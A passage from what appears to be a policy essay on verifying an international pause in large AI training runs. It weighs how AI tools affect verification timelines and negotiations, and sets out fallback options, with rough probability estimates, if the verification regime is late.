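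AI would shorten the build only modestly. If it halved the time for prototypes and for the security review in the middling schedule, the build would take 42 months instead of 48. The faster prototypes would save no time, because the review would still have to wait for the rules. Factories would still need time to make the devices, and electricians would still need time to install them. A trial meant to reveal faults that build up over weeks also has to last for weeks.

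Even the six months saved in the review are uncertain. A better reviewer finds more flaws, and each one takes time to repair. Neither side would accept a clean result from the other's AI model, so each would run its own and then argue about any differences. An attacker could use the same tools, and a device that passed in the first year might be vulnerable to methods discovered in the third. Scher and Thiergart think it may be very difficult to build verification that resists highly capable AI opponents.

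AI could also shorten the holding time. Much of the work of making training more efficient is research and programming, which Scher and Thiergart think AI may automate relatively early. If AI assistance raised the yearly efficiency gain from 1.5-fold to threefold, the holding time would shrink by three and a half years, while the engineering would finish six months sooner. AI assistance therefore helps the parties only if they can direct it mainly at verification and keep it away from secret research on training.

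Negotiations would not speed up as much. An AI model could translate proposals, compare drafts and calculate how many violations a given rule would miss. A leader would still have to decide how many missed violations to accept, and persuade a legislature and the armed forces to accept that number too. In 1963, Kennedy and Khrushchev could not have settled whether five inspections were enough by calculating faster.

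Better AI might even prolong the talks. War on the Rocks argues that analytic tools that detect more cheating also extract more secrets from the same records. A rival might use a series of harmless-looking reports about chip use to work out how often a company runs experiments or how reliable a country's computing is. A government would have to consider what a rival could learn from stored records with future tools, so it might demand new limits on data it had already agreed to share. Its domestic opponents could then cite the remaining uncertainty to ask for more assurance.

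### If the work is late

If the deadline passes before the verification regime is ready, the parties can extend the halt, resume some training under whatever checks they have, or resume without verification.

An extension is reasonable when the remaining work is short and well defined, such as the last three months of trial operation. It is a poor choice when the governments still disagree about the rules, because more time may not produce an agreement. A longer extension also gives any hidden project more time to finish. If such a project has a 3% chance of finishing each month once the expected holding time has passed, a six-month extension carries a 17% risk that it will finish. Searching again for hidden chips would reduce that risk, so any extension should include a new search. Each extension should also list the unfinished items and expire automatically, since parties that prefer the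 halt could otherwise renew it year after year, as happened in effect with whaling.

A partial restart needs less equipment than a full one. If two of the five planned sites had passed their tests, one in each country, training could resume there under a low limit while the other sites stayed shut. The parties should open sites in both countries on the same day, because otherwise the slower country would have a reason to block the faster one.

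Checks that rely on people could fill some of the gaps. Baker and colleagues describe staff interviews, ordinary intelligence work, and programs that protect and reward whistleblowers, all of which governments could use at short notice. Large training projects have many potential witnesses. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper lists 287 contributors, and Google's Gemini paper lists 1,254. If 287 people knew about a violation and each independently had a 0.5% chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one would do so is 76%. With 30 carefully chosen people, it would be 14%. Baker and colleagues warn that a state could use a small, closely watched group, and that AI may reduce how many people it needs. These checks therefore work better on large projects at declared sites than on small secret ones.

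An unverified restart is the most dangerous outcome. It may still happen if a government learns that a hidden run is almost finished, because staying halted would only let the cheater get further ahead. The parties could limit the damage by agreeing beforehand on a weaker fallback arrangement. War on the Rocks describes one in which both countries declare any training run above a certain size in advance. Laboratories would keep tamper-evident records, and a joint technical office would compare the declarations with chip inventories and other monitoring.

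This arrangement would let training continue without limits on capability, so it would do little to make the resulting models safe. Its purpose is to reduce surprise, since each side would learn of a rival's declared runs before they began. In 1961 the other nuclear powers had a day or two of warning before the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing. Half-finished taps and registries could be enough to support part of the arrangement.
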